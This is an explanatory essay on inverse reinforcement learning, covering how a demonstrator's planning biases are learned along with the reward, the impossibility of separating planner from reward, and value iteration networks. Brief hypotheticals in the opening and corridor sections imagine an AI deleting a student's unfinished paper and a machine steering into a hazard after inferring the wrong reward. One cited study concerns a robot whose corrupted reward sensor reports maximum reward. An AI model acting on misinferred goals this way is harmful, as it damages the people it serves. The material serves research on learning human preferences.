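# Learning a Demonstrator's Planning Bias Together with the Reward in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

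## Inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a person's goals by searching for those that would explain how the person carries out a task. The inferred goals depend heavily on assumptions about how people turn goals into actions. Most methods assume that people choose the best available action, apart from random mistakes. Other methods drop this assumption and try to learn from data how the person plans, including their mistakes, while also learning the goals.

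*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019), the central study of that second approach, introduces the problem with an example. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student planned well has to find a goal that the behaviour serves, and might conclude that the student likes to lose sleep chasing a deadline and then miss it. A more sensible observer knows about the planning fallacy, the human tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, and concludes that the student wanted to finish on time but misjudged the work. But the same events also fit a student who overestimated the time required and wanted to finish even later.

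A wrong diagnosis can do harm. If the observer blames the missed deadline on an excessive taste for immediate rewards, the author seems to have spent long nights writing because they enjoyed it. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that therefore deletes the unfinished paper so that its author can enjoy writing it again.

### Tasks, rewards and plans

Researchers model the person's task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task that unfolds step by step. It has a set of states S, the situations the person can be in, and a set of actions A. The transition probability T(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and it depends only on the current state and action. The reward function r assigns each state, or each state and action, a number for how much the person wants it. The horizon H is the number of steps the person plans for. Shah and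 colleagues separate out the reward function, because it is the unknown in inverse reinforcement learning, and call the other parts the world model.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. We compare policies by their expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward d steps away is multiplied by γ^d, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

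The Q-value of an action, Q(s,a), is the discounted total that a person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · Σ T(s′|s,a) · max Q(s′,a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available in each. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states the first action might lead to.

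The equation has Q on both sides, and value iteration solves it by repetition. It starts by giving every state the value zero. In each pass, it computes the right-hand side for every state and action from the current values, then resets each state's value to the largest Q-value found there. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that when γ is below 1, each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge from any starting guess.

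Suppose a corridor has three squares, a person can collect a single reward of 10 on the third, and γ = 0.9. After one pass of value iteration, the third square has a value of 10 and the other two are still at zero. The middle square gets a value of 9 on the second pass, and the first square gets 8.1 on the third. Value spreads from the reward by one square per pass. After the final pass, the optimal policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

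### From behaviour back to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the policy of a demonstrator, the person being observed, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Rawat and Rust date the inverse approach to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. It is useful because nobody knows how to write down a suitable reward for tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, but people can easily demonstrate them.

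A program could also copy the demonstrator's actions, but it would then repeat the demonstrator's errors and have little guidance in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. A program with the right reward function can make its own plans instead. In the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of, a reward model with 360 million parameters learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

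To infer rewards from actions, the observer needs a rule that connects them. The simplest rule is optimality, which assumes that the demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q-value. It gives suboptimal actions probability zero, so a single mistake by the demonstrator rules out the true reward function.

Boltzmann rationality softens the rule. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

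P(a|s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s,a))

The coefficient β controls how noisy the demonstrator's choices are. At β = 0 they are uniformly random, and as β grows they approach optimality. If β is 1 and two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, the demonstrator takes the better one 73 per cent of the time. Shah and colleagues write the rule without the coefficient, as P(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)), which sets β to 1.

Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person chooses optimally given everything they know, but the observer does not see some of what the person considers. The randomness then reflects the observer's ignorance, not the person's error. On either interpretation, the unexplained part of each choice is independent of the unexplained parts of earlier choices.

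There is a decent case for the Boltzmann rule. A usable model of a person has to give every action a fair amount of probability and give better actions more, and the rule does this while assuming little else. Rohin Shah agreed with most of this argument in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. The rule remains standard, and Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, still describe approximate optimality as the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning. They also point out that the rule represents a person's inability to optimise but doesn't model learning or exploration. A film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers makes poor choices at first, mainly because they are still learning what they like rather than because of random slips.

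### A mistake in every demonstration

Random slips do limited damage because they cancel out as observations accumulate, but a systematic bias, meaning a repeatable departure from optimal planning, does not. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate the difference with a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, even though route B is the best.

Suppose a Boltzmann observer sees the person take route A four days in a row. There are only two routes, β is 1, and the true Q-values are 2 for route B and 1 for route A. Under the true reward function, the observer calculates a 27 per cent chance of A on a given day, and so about a 0.5 per cent chance of four A's in a row. If the Q-values were swapped, so that the person preferred A, the chance of four A's would be about 29 per cent. An observer who initially thought the two reward functions equally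 likely would now assign 98 per cent probability to the wrong one.

Assuming more noise does not recover the true reward function. If the person chose by tossing a coin, the chance of four A's would be about 6 per cent, still well below the 29 per cent under the swapped values, and the choices would carry no information about rewards. Watching for longer does not help either. After ten days of route A, the odds in favour of the swapped values are about 22,000 to 1. An observer free to choose any gap between the two Q-values does worse still. Nine A's in ten days give a best-fitting gap of 2.2 in favour of A, and with ten A's the estimate tends to infinity.

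Laidlaw and Dragan consider the same walker when the reward function is known and fixed. Even after four days of evidence, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because under its formula the action in a given state is independent of all earlier actions. The model has no quantity that could record that a person keeps making the same mistake, so when the reward function is unknown, inference attributes the mistake to the reward function.

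Shah told Filan that a Boltzmann observer could keep the true reward function only by believing that the person flips a coin at each decision and gets tails every time. Filan added that the observer would instead conclude that the person prefers the bad action.

An observer who has inferred the wrong values can still predict behaviour well. With the swapped values, the observer expects route A on the fifth day and is probably right. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict each cigarette and still fail to identify what the smoker values. The paper also shows that a better model of the person can reverse the inferred preference. In one example, a simulated diner picks a donut shop in two episodes out of three and a vegetarian cafe in the third.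 A model without systematic bias infers a preference for donuts and treats the third episode as noise. A model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the cafe. This modest preference seems about right for three observations, and the probability rises when the observer considers heavy random noise less likely beforehand.

### The planner

The natural repair is to give the mistake a place of its own. Shah and colleagues do so by treating behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a planner. The planner, written D, is the function that turns a world model w and a reward function r into the demonstrator's policy π, biases included:

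π = D(w, r)

The two usual assumptions are both choices of the planner D that the researcher makes before seeing any data. One is value iteration followed by taking the best action, and the other is value iteration followed by choosing an action with the Boltzmann rule. For the graduate student, the reward function would contain the wish to meet the deadline, and D would contain the habit of planning as if the work took half as long as it does.

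"Planner" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. Filan objected that many human biases are false beliefs about the world, and that hardly anyone has an exact model of it from which to plan badly. Shah answered that people with false beliefs still fit the scheme, because their planner takes in the true world model, distorts it, and then plans with the distorted version. He put "planning module" in scare quotes, and the scheme requires only a stable relation between tasks, goals and behaviour, not a planning component in the brain.

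Knowing the planner is useful when it stays the same across tasks. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use nearly the same definition but tie each planner to a single environment. Shah and colleagues make the world model an input, so that one planner can apply to many tasks and evidence about a bias in one task can correct the interpretation of behaviour in another. They concede that this is a strong assumption, because people may well plan in the same way across variations of one task but probably have special rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

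### Five simulated biases

Testing such a method on real people is hard because nobody has an independent record of their true reward functions. Shah and colleagues therefore simulate the demonstrators. Each one moves around a grid where some squares carry positive rewards and others negative ones. It can step in any of four directions or stay put, and each step has some chance of slipping sideways. Each biased demonstrator plans with a modified form of value iteration.

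Two of the five have a bias about time. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, people typically choose the $110, but on day 30 they sometimes take the $100 instead. Discounting by a constant factor γ cannot produce this reversal, because each extra day reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting can produce it, by multiplying a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the strength of the effect. With k = 1 and delays in days, the two offers are worth 3.23 and 3.44 at first, and 100 and 55 on day 30. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) say in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* that researchers still use the constant factor for its mathematical properties, despite the behavioural evidence for the hyperbolic form.

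In value iteration, this change means that the value of an action depends on how far in the future the person imagines taking it, as well as on the state. Evans and colleagues write the value at delay d as

EU(s,a,d) = U(s,a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′,a′,d+1)

where U is the reward. Everything then turns on the imagined next action a′. A naive discounter imagines its future self choosing as it would choose today, with the reward already d+1 steps off. A sophisticated discounter imagines the choice its future self will really make, with the delay reset to zero.

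The naive and sophisticated discounters behave differently in the following grid example, which again uses invented numbers and k = 1. A donut shop with a reward of 10 is four steps away. A cafe with a reward of 19 is six steps away by a path that passes the shop, or eight steps away by a detour that avoids it. At the start, the shop has a discounted value of 10/5 = 2 and the cafe by the short path has 19/7 = 2.7, so the naive discounter sets off for the cafe along the short path. Three steps later, the shop is one step away with a value of 5, and the cafe is three steps away with a value of 4.75, so the naive discounter goes to the shop instead. The sophisticated discounter foresees at the start that the short path would end at the shop, with a value of 2, so it takes the detour to the cafe, which has a value of 19/9 = 2.1.

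Shah and colleagues' simulated paths have the same shape. The naive demonstrator heads for the large reward but stays at a smaller one once it gets close, while the sophisticated demonstrator takes a longer and more dangerous route. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) explains that a sophisticated agent still favours its present self but is realistic about what its later selves will do. If no detour exists, Evans and colleagues' sophisticated diner may walk straight to the nearest donut shop.

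Sophistication also makes the planning problem harder to state, because the policy has to be the best response to itself. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that a deterministic policy of this kind always exists in tasks certain to end within a fixed number of steps. The proof works backwards from the final states. In tasks without that limit, there may be only randomised policies of this kind.

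It is still unclear how much hyperbolic choices reflect a taste for the present. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found nearly the same pattern in tasks that required similar computations but involved no delay, and the pattern grew stronger as they made the problems more complex. If computing errors explain part of the pattern, the same person's planner will look different on easy and hard tasks, which makes it harder to assume that one planner fits all of them.

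The third bias, myopia, is the simplest to build. The demonstrator plans over a short horizon, which is the same as stopping value iteration after a few passes. In the corridor above, two passes leave the first square with a value of zero, so a demonstrator standing there has no reason to move towards the reward. On the larger grid, the myopic demonstrator goes straight to a small reward nearby without considering the largest one. Chan and colleagues also describe getting similar behaviour by keeping all the passes and lowering γ.

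Overconfidence and underconfidence change the transition probabilities that the demonstrator plans with, but not the time horizon. An overconfident demonstrator overestimates the probability of a step's most likely outcome, and an underconfident one underestimates it. Chan and colleagues model these distortions by raising each probability to a power n, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a step succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An overconfident demonstrator with n = 2 puts the chance of a slip to a given side at about 1.5 per cent, while an underconfident one with n = 0.5 puts it at about 21 per cent.

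The effect shows up near squares with negative reward. If a square with a reward of −10 lies beside the path, the true expected loss from walking past it is 1, but the overconfident demonstrator estimates 0.15 and the underconfident one 2.1. The overconfident demonstrator therefore skips a worthwhile detour that reduces reward by 0.5, while the underconfident one takes a detour that reduces it by 1.5, which is more than the expected loss it avoids. In the simulations, the overconfident demonstrator follows the shortest path along the edge of a large region of negative reward, and the underconfident one goes far around negative squares that it would probably never have touched.

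These two biases are simplified stand-ins for documented errors in human probability judgement, such as rating an event as more likely because it comes easily to mind. Shah and colleagues simplified them because the real errors depend too much on context to carry over to a grid in any obvious way. They present all five biases as illustrations, since real people may be suboptimal in ways that nobody has described. They accept that a method built for a specific bias is better when the researcher can name that bias in advance.

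Each of the five biases alters the Q-values but does not determine how the demonstrator acts on them. Shah and colleagues therefore simulate each bias with two demonstrators. One always takes the action with the highest altered Q-value. The other applies the Boltzmann rule to the altered Q-values, so its behaviour has both a systematic bias and random noise.

Chan and colleagues extend the list by altering other terms of the Bellman equation. To simulate loss aversion, for example, they pass every reward through a function f that magnifies losses relative to gains before planning begins. As they note, this is equivalent to unbiased planning with the reward function f(r). A loss-averse person who wants r and an unbiased person who wants f(r) will therefore act identically in every state. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann published a theorem showing that this kind of ambiguity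 affects every attempt to infer both the planner and the reward from behaviour alone.

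## Why behaviour alone cannot separate the planner from the reward

Loss aversion is one case of this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, for any behaviour and any proposed reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the world model and the demonstrator's complete policy π, including what the demonstrator would do in situations that never come up. The observer can therefore predict every action already and would learn nothing by watching for longer. With a single fixed world model, the planner p needs only a reward function r as its input. A pair (p, r) is compatible with the observed policy if p(r) = π.

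Their first theorem has a short proof. Take any policy π and any reward function r, and let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(r) = π, so the pair is compatible. This works for every r, so the behaviour does not restrict the reward function at all. It hardly restricts the planner either, since any planner that produces π for at least one reward function belongs to a compatible pair.

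Nobody would offer such a planner as a serious account of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs of this sort degenerate, and they build three of them from the policy alone:

- The indifferent planner returns π for every reward function. Its partner is a reward of zero everywhere. This describes someone who wants nothing and follows a rulebook.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores the future. Its partner gives 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for every other action. This person's only wish is to do exactly what they already do.
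- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner gives −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for the rest, so this person dislikes everything they do and does it anyway.

The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both parts negated, and the same operation works on any planner. The negative of p treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite:

(−p)(r) = p(−r)

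If a planner p and reward r are compatible with a policy π, then the inverted-reward solution (−p, −r) is too, because (−p)(−r) = p(r) = π. If p is optimal, −p minimises reward, so the behaviour of a person who gets what they want also fits a person who wants the reverse and fails as completely as possible.

### A treat and a hazard

A person starts in the middle of a corridor of five squares and takes two steps, each to the left or the right. Reaching the left end brings a treat worth +1, and reaching the right end brings a hazard worth −1. Rewards are not discounted. The person walks left twice and gets the treat.

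The table lists five explanations that all predict this walk. For each one, it gives the route a machine would take if it inferred that explanation's reward function and maximised it, and that route's true return. The last column is the suboptimality gap, which is the best achievable return under the inferred reward minus the return of the person's own walk under it.

| Planner | Inferred reward function | Machine's route | True return | Suboptimality gap |
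|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | +1 at the left end, −1 at the right end (correct) | Left, left | +1 | 0 |
| Minimises total reward | −1 at the left end, +1 at the right end | Right, right | −1 | 2 |
| Ignores reward | 0 everywhere | Any | −1 to +1 | 0 |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step left, 0 for each step right | Left, left | +1 | 0 |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step left, 0 for each step right | Right, right | −1 | 2 |

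The inverted reward sends the machine into the hazard, which is the worst outcome the corridor allows. A reward of zero makes every route equally good, and if the machine moves left or right with equal probability at each step, it reaches the hazard a quarter of the time. The reward for stepping left produces the correct walk, but only because nothing has changed since the demonstration. If someone swaps the treat and the hazard, the machine still walks left, because it has copied the person's actions without learning anything about treats.

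A cautious machine might look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever reward function is correct. Suppose it considers only the correct reward and its inverse. A policy with an expected return of x under the correct reward has a return of −x under the inverse. Its regret, the return it loses compared with the best policy, is 1 − x under the correct reward and 1 + x under the inverse. These average 1, so at least one is 1 or more. The largest possible regret is 2, from walking into the hazard when the treat was available, so every policy risks at least half of the worst possible loss. The machine can limit its risk to exactly half by stepping left and then right, which returns it to the middle with nothing.

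Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved the general version of this bound for a different problem, in which an agent sees reward readings that may be false. For example, a house robot's reward sensor might short-circuit in the shower and report the maximum reward. They pair each reward function R with 1 − R, so any policy's totals under the two add up to the number of steps and average half that number. Armstrong and Mindermann adapted the bound by treating the person's behaviour as a corrupted version of the optimal policy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reaches the same fraction by a different argument, showing that if the set of possible rewards is rich enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value under some reward function in the set.

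These worst-case results apply to an observer who assumes nothing about which planners or rewards are likely. An observer with justified assumptions may do much better.

### Why more tasks do not help

Researchers knew before 2017 that behaviour does not fully determine the reward function, but the ambiguities they had studied were milder. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), for example, express the same preferences on different scales.

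Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the reward function will be used. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat an ambiguity as harmless if all the compatible reward functions lead to the same outcome in the intended use. Their examples include potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and a matching penalty for leaving it. A bonus of 0.3 for entering the second square of the corridor and a penalty of 0.3 for leaving it don't change the total reward for any two-step walk. The inverted reward rescales the true one by −1, but the guarantee covers only rescaling by positive numbers.

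Other ambiguities are harmful but go away with more varied observations. Suppose an observer of the corridor wonders whether the right end is a hazard or a second, smaller treat worth +0.5. The person's walk to the left fits both. The observer can block off the left end and see whether the person now walks to the right end, as they would for a treat but not for a hazard. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can choose any transition probabilities needs only a small number of such experiments to learn the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible.

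That proof requires the person to act optimally in every environment. Otherwise, behaviour in the blocked corridor cannot rule out the inverted reward, because a person who minimises −r also avoids the right end, where −r is +1. In any world model, a policy's expected total of −r is minus its expected total of r, so negating the reward reverses the ranking of policies, and minimising −r selects the same policies as maximising r.

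Observing the demonstrator for longer does not separate the planner from the reward either. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two worlds that produce exactly the same records but call for different actions. A procedure that uses only the records must behave the same way in both worlds, so its probabilities of success in the two worlds sum to at most 1. In at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time, however long the records are.

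Shah and colleagues assume that one planner applies to many tasks, which counts against some degenerate pairs. An indifferent planner would need a separate entry for the person's behaviour in each task, and those entries would not predict behaviour in a new task. But the inverted pair predicts behaviour in new tasks exactly as well as the true pair does. They accept that, because of the inverted reward, their assumption does not escape the impossibility result.

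Recent work on choosing informative environments still relies on an assumption about the planner to determine the sign of the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first assumes that the expert is optimal apart from a particular kind of randomness, close to the Boltzmann rule. It then relaxes this assumption, requiring only that the expert behave that way for a reward function near the true one. Neither assumption holds for a person whose planner minimises reward.

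### Why simplicity does not help

Machine learning has similar theorems, called no-free-lunch theorems, and the usual way around them is to prefer simple explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but a learner that favours smooth ones often predicts the next point well. The main contribution of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is an argument that preferring simple explanations does not let the observer separate the planner from the reward.

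The simplicity of an object can be measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Adding a short instruction, "apply p to r", to the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, r) gives a program for the policy π. A few more lines turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. For example, one line can define a planner that returns π regardless of the reward, and another can define a reward that is 1 when an action matches π and 0 when it doesn't. Each degenerate pair is therefore more complex than the simplest compatible pair by at most a constant c, which doesn't depend on the person.

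Producing the inverted pair takes even less code, because a programmer only has to insert two minus signs. The complexities of (p, r) and (−p, −r) differ by at most c, and either pair could be the shorter. Control engineers routinely write planners that minimise a cost, and in a language built around such planners the minimising pair would need fewer symbols. A preference for short programs would then favour whichever sign the language's designer happened to choose, and no observation of the person could correct it.

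The proofs are valid, but they depend on what counts as a reasonable programming language. Kolmogorov complexity varies between languages by an arbitrarily large constant, and someone could design a language in which the single character 0 encodes the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such tricks by considering only c-reasonable languages, in which the constructions above add at most c to the length of a program. The result then follows almost at once, so the main claim is that c is small for ordinary languages, which they support by pointing out how little code each construction takes. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem, but it is hard to picture a practical language in which adding two minus signs takes much code.

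Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that it must contain a great deal of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner has to specify the size of the bias in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between individuals and even within one person when the order of questions changes, and that centuries of work have produced no simple recipe for inferring what people want from their behaviour.

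These arguments make it likely that the true pair is complex, but they don't show that it is more complex than the degenerate pairs. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program for a person's policy might work by representing what the person wants and how they go about getting it. The degenerate pairs, which contain the policy, would then be slightly longer than the true pair. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference where the paper appeared, criticised an earlier version for assuming without justification that the facts about a person's biases remain complex once the policy is known. The reviewer later found the authors' explanation convincing. Another reviewer complained of strong claims with no evidence from human subjects.

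The problem posed by the inverted reward does not depend on the conjecture. If the true pair of planner and reward were the simplest of all, a preference for simplicity might rule out the rulebook and the wish to do what one already does, but the inverted pair would still be about as simple as the true one.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. A penalty on running time doesn't count against the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Penalising only the reward function favours the zero reward, and penalising only the planner favours the greedy one. Machine learning systems use another method, regularisation, which penalises a network for extreme settings or for straying from a chosen starting point. Introducing Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah pointed out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov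 complexity. He thought the result suggested, but didn't prove, that regularisation would fail as well.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People routinely judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from watching behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, meaning claims about the planner, the reward function or both that observation cannot establish but that let an observer choose among the compatible pairs. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

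The gap is also visible in probability theory. To work out how likely a policy is under a given reward function, an observer has to average over planners:

P(π|r) = Σ P(π|r,p) · P(p)

The sum runs over all planners p, and P(p) is the probability the observer assigns to p before seeing any behaviour. If the observer starts by giving equal probability to a maximiser and a minimiser, and to r and −r, no amount of behaviour will separate r from −r.

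The near-optimality assumption is that the demonstrator's planner is close to one that maximises reward. It is normative in the sense that an observer cannot confirm it by checking how well the demonstrator does, because measuring success requires the reward function. Shah and colleagues describe it as a weaker form of the usual assumption of Boltzmann rationality. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, express a version of it as a numerical upper limit on the demonstrator's suboptimality gap.

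In the corridor, a limit below 2 on the suboptimality gap excludes both explanations that send the machine into the hazard, but not the zero reward, under which every walk is optimal, or the reward for stepping left, which the person's walk maximises. A stronger requirement, that the planner itself be near-optimal for all reward functions, excludes the indifferent planner, which never responds to rewards, and the greedy planner, which does not look far enough ahead to account for a treat two steps away. An optimal planner combined with the reward for stepping left still fits the person's walk, but Amin and Singh's method of varying the environment can help here. If the observer swaps the treat and the hazard, a person who wants the treat will turn right.

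Assuming that the demonstrator is near-optimal can also give the wrong answer. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has four tens. These two reward functions are exact opposites. Given the true odds, calling is much more likely to win money than to lose it, so an observer who assumes near-optimality will conclude that Alice wants the money, and will get the sign of her reward wrong if she is trying to lose.

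Evidence from inside Alice's head might settle the question. If a computer program made her decisions, an observer could check whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represented it. A brain has no labelled variables. Even a fully known mechanism can leave the question open. Armstrong's post describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider throws a switch, and then presses another. The switch might override what the agent wants, free it to pursue what it wanted all along, or change what it wants.

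### In theory and in practice

Shah expected the theorem to matter as little in practice as the other no-free-lunch theorems. Those theorems concern performance across all conceivable problems, but learning systems still succeed because real problems have regularities. He thought it safe to assume that people do not systematically minimise what they want, which rules out the worst of the false solutions. He still held this view after running the experiments, but he had come to doubt that learning the planner was the right way to act on it.

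Armstrong and Mindermann disagree with Shah and colleagues about how much the observer has to assume, but the two sides are closer than they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann also hope that a few minimal assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient, and they call an early version of Shah and colleagues' method a promising first try. In the discussion below Armstrong's post, a reader argued that a few obvious facts would be enough. For example, someone who picks up a knife in the kitchen makes a sandwich and does not stab themselves, which is evidence against a reward for being stabbed. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward function takes at most one bit of information, but a vast number of others remain. In his view, adding enough constraints to exclude them all amounts to writing the true reward function by hand.

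The reader's example already assumes that the person plans near-optimally, which is the kind of assumption in dispute, since the sandwich also fits a person who wanted the wound and planned badly. The assumption is very plausible, and that supports Shah. But it is most useful for settling the overall sign of the reward, which almost nobody doubted. It is much less useful for interpreting someone who does well in general and has one persistent habit. A person who walks to work by the slower route every day is near-optimal whether they like that route or have never tried the other one.

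Predictive accuracy cannot show which explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour is correct, because the rival explanations predict the same actions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares them to two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data can change the relative probability of the two theories, and this hardly matters because both predict equally well. But the choice between two opposite reward functions matters a great deal, because a machine that maximises the wrong one does harm.

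Useful evidence has to come from cases where researchers know the true reward function independently of the demonstrator's behaviour. With simulated demonstrators, they can remove the near-optimality assumption and see whether the learner settles on inverted rewards, as happened in some of Shah and colleagues' gridworld runs. If it rarely did, that would favour Shah's view, at least for that network and those biases. Testing with real people is harder. Researchers would need tasks with undisputed goals, such as winning a game for money, including some where people reliably do worse than chance, because on those tasks assuming near-optimality would lead the learner away from the true reward.

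## The value iteration network as a model of the planner

Shah and colleagues needed a planner that could accept any gridworld and any reward function, return a policy, and be trained on examples until its policies matched the demonstrator's. They chose the value iteration network (VIN), which Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) had introduced in *Value Iteration Networks*. A VIN is a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of value iteration, with adjustable numbers, called weights, in place of the known transition probabilities and discount factor.

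Tamar and colleagues wanted a network that could learn to navigate one set of maps and then navigate new ones, so they trained the value iteration network on the moves of an optimal planner. They did not intend it as a model of people. Shah and colleagues trained it on the moves of biased demonstrators instead, hoping that its weights would encode the biases.

### Value iteration in layers

A VIN treats a gridworld as an image with one pixel per square. Its main operation is convolution, which slides a small window of weights across the image. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds up the results. A step in a gridworld goes no further than a neighbouring square, so a three-by-three window covers every square reachable in one step.

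The planning part of the network starts from a reward map R, which has one number for each square. Each action has its own windows of weights, and sliding them across the grid gives one map of Q-values per action. Taking the largest Q-value at each square then gives a single map of values. The network feeds this value map back in alongside the reward map and repeats the calculation K times. Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018), in *Gated Path Planning Networks*, write the k-th update with separate weights for rewards and values. In slightly simpler notation, it is

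Qₖ(x,a) = Σ [ Wᴿ(a,δ) · R(x+δ) + Wⱽ(a,δ) · Vₖ₋₁(x+δ) ]

Vₖ(x) = max Qₖ(x,a)

The sum runs over the nine positions δ in the window around square x, and the maximum is over the actions a. The values V₀ are all zero. After the last update, the network selects the Q-values for the square where the person is standing, and a final layer turns them into action probabilities. The simplest form of this layer is the Boltzmann rule.

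Each part corresponds to something in the Bellman equation or in the way a person uses it:

| Part of the network | Counterpart in planning |
|---|---|
| Reward map R, weighted by Wᴿ | Immediate reward r(s,a) |
| Weights Wⱽ | Discounted transition probabilities, γ · T(s′\|s,a) |
| Previous value map Vₖ₋₁ | Current estimate of max Q(s′,a′) |
| Maximum over the action maps | Choice of the best action |
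| Number of updates K | Horizon H |
| Final layer | Rule for choosing among Q-values |

If the weights equal these quantities, K updates of the network are K passes of value iteration. But the design doesn't force the weights to equal them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* that the transition weights need not be probabilities or add up to one. Depending on its weights, the same network can plan exactly, plan with a bias, or hardly plan at all.

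The weights are the same in every square, so they cannot represent both that a step to the right usually succeeds and that it fails when a wall is in the way. An earlier part of the network compensates by computing the reward map R from the picture of the grid. When Tamar and colleagues inspected R, they found large negative values at obstacles, a large positive value at the goal and slightly negative values elsewhere. The network had learned to treat walls as places to avoid rather than as places nobody can enter, so it still allows every action in every state. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that this is harmful, and that a VIN often gets trapped at a local peak of its own value map and stops moving.

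### A strip of five squares

Suppose a person is on a strip of five squares with a reward of 1 on the last square, and the discount factor is 0.9. The person can step left, step right or stay put, and never slips. In the earlier corridor the person could collect the reward only once, but here anyone who stays on the last square collects it again at every step. A VIN with exact weights produces these values:

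| After update | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.71 | 2.71 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 3.10 | 4.10 |
| Limit | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9 | 10 |

After three updates, the first two squares still have a value of zero. On either square, every action has a Q-value of zero, so the Boltzmann rule gives each action a probability of one third. In general, K updates let a reward affect choices up to K − 1 steps away.

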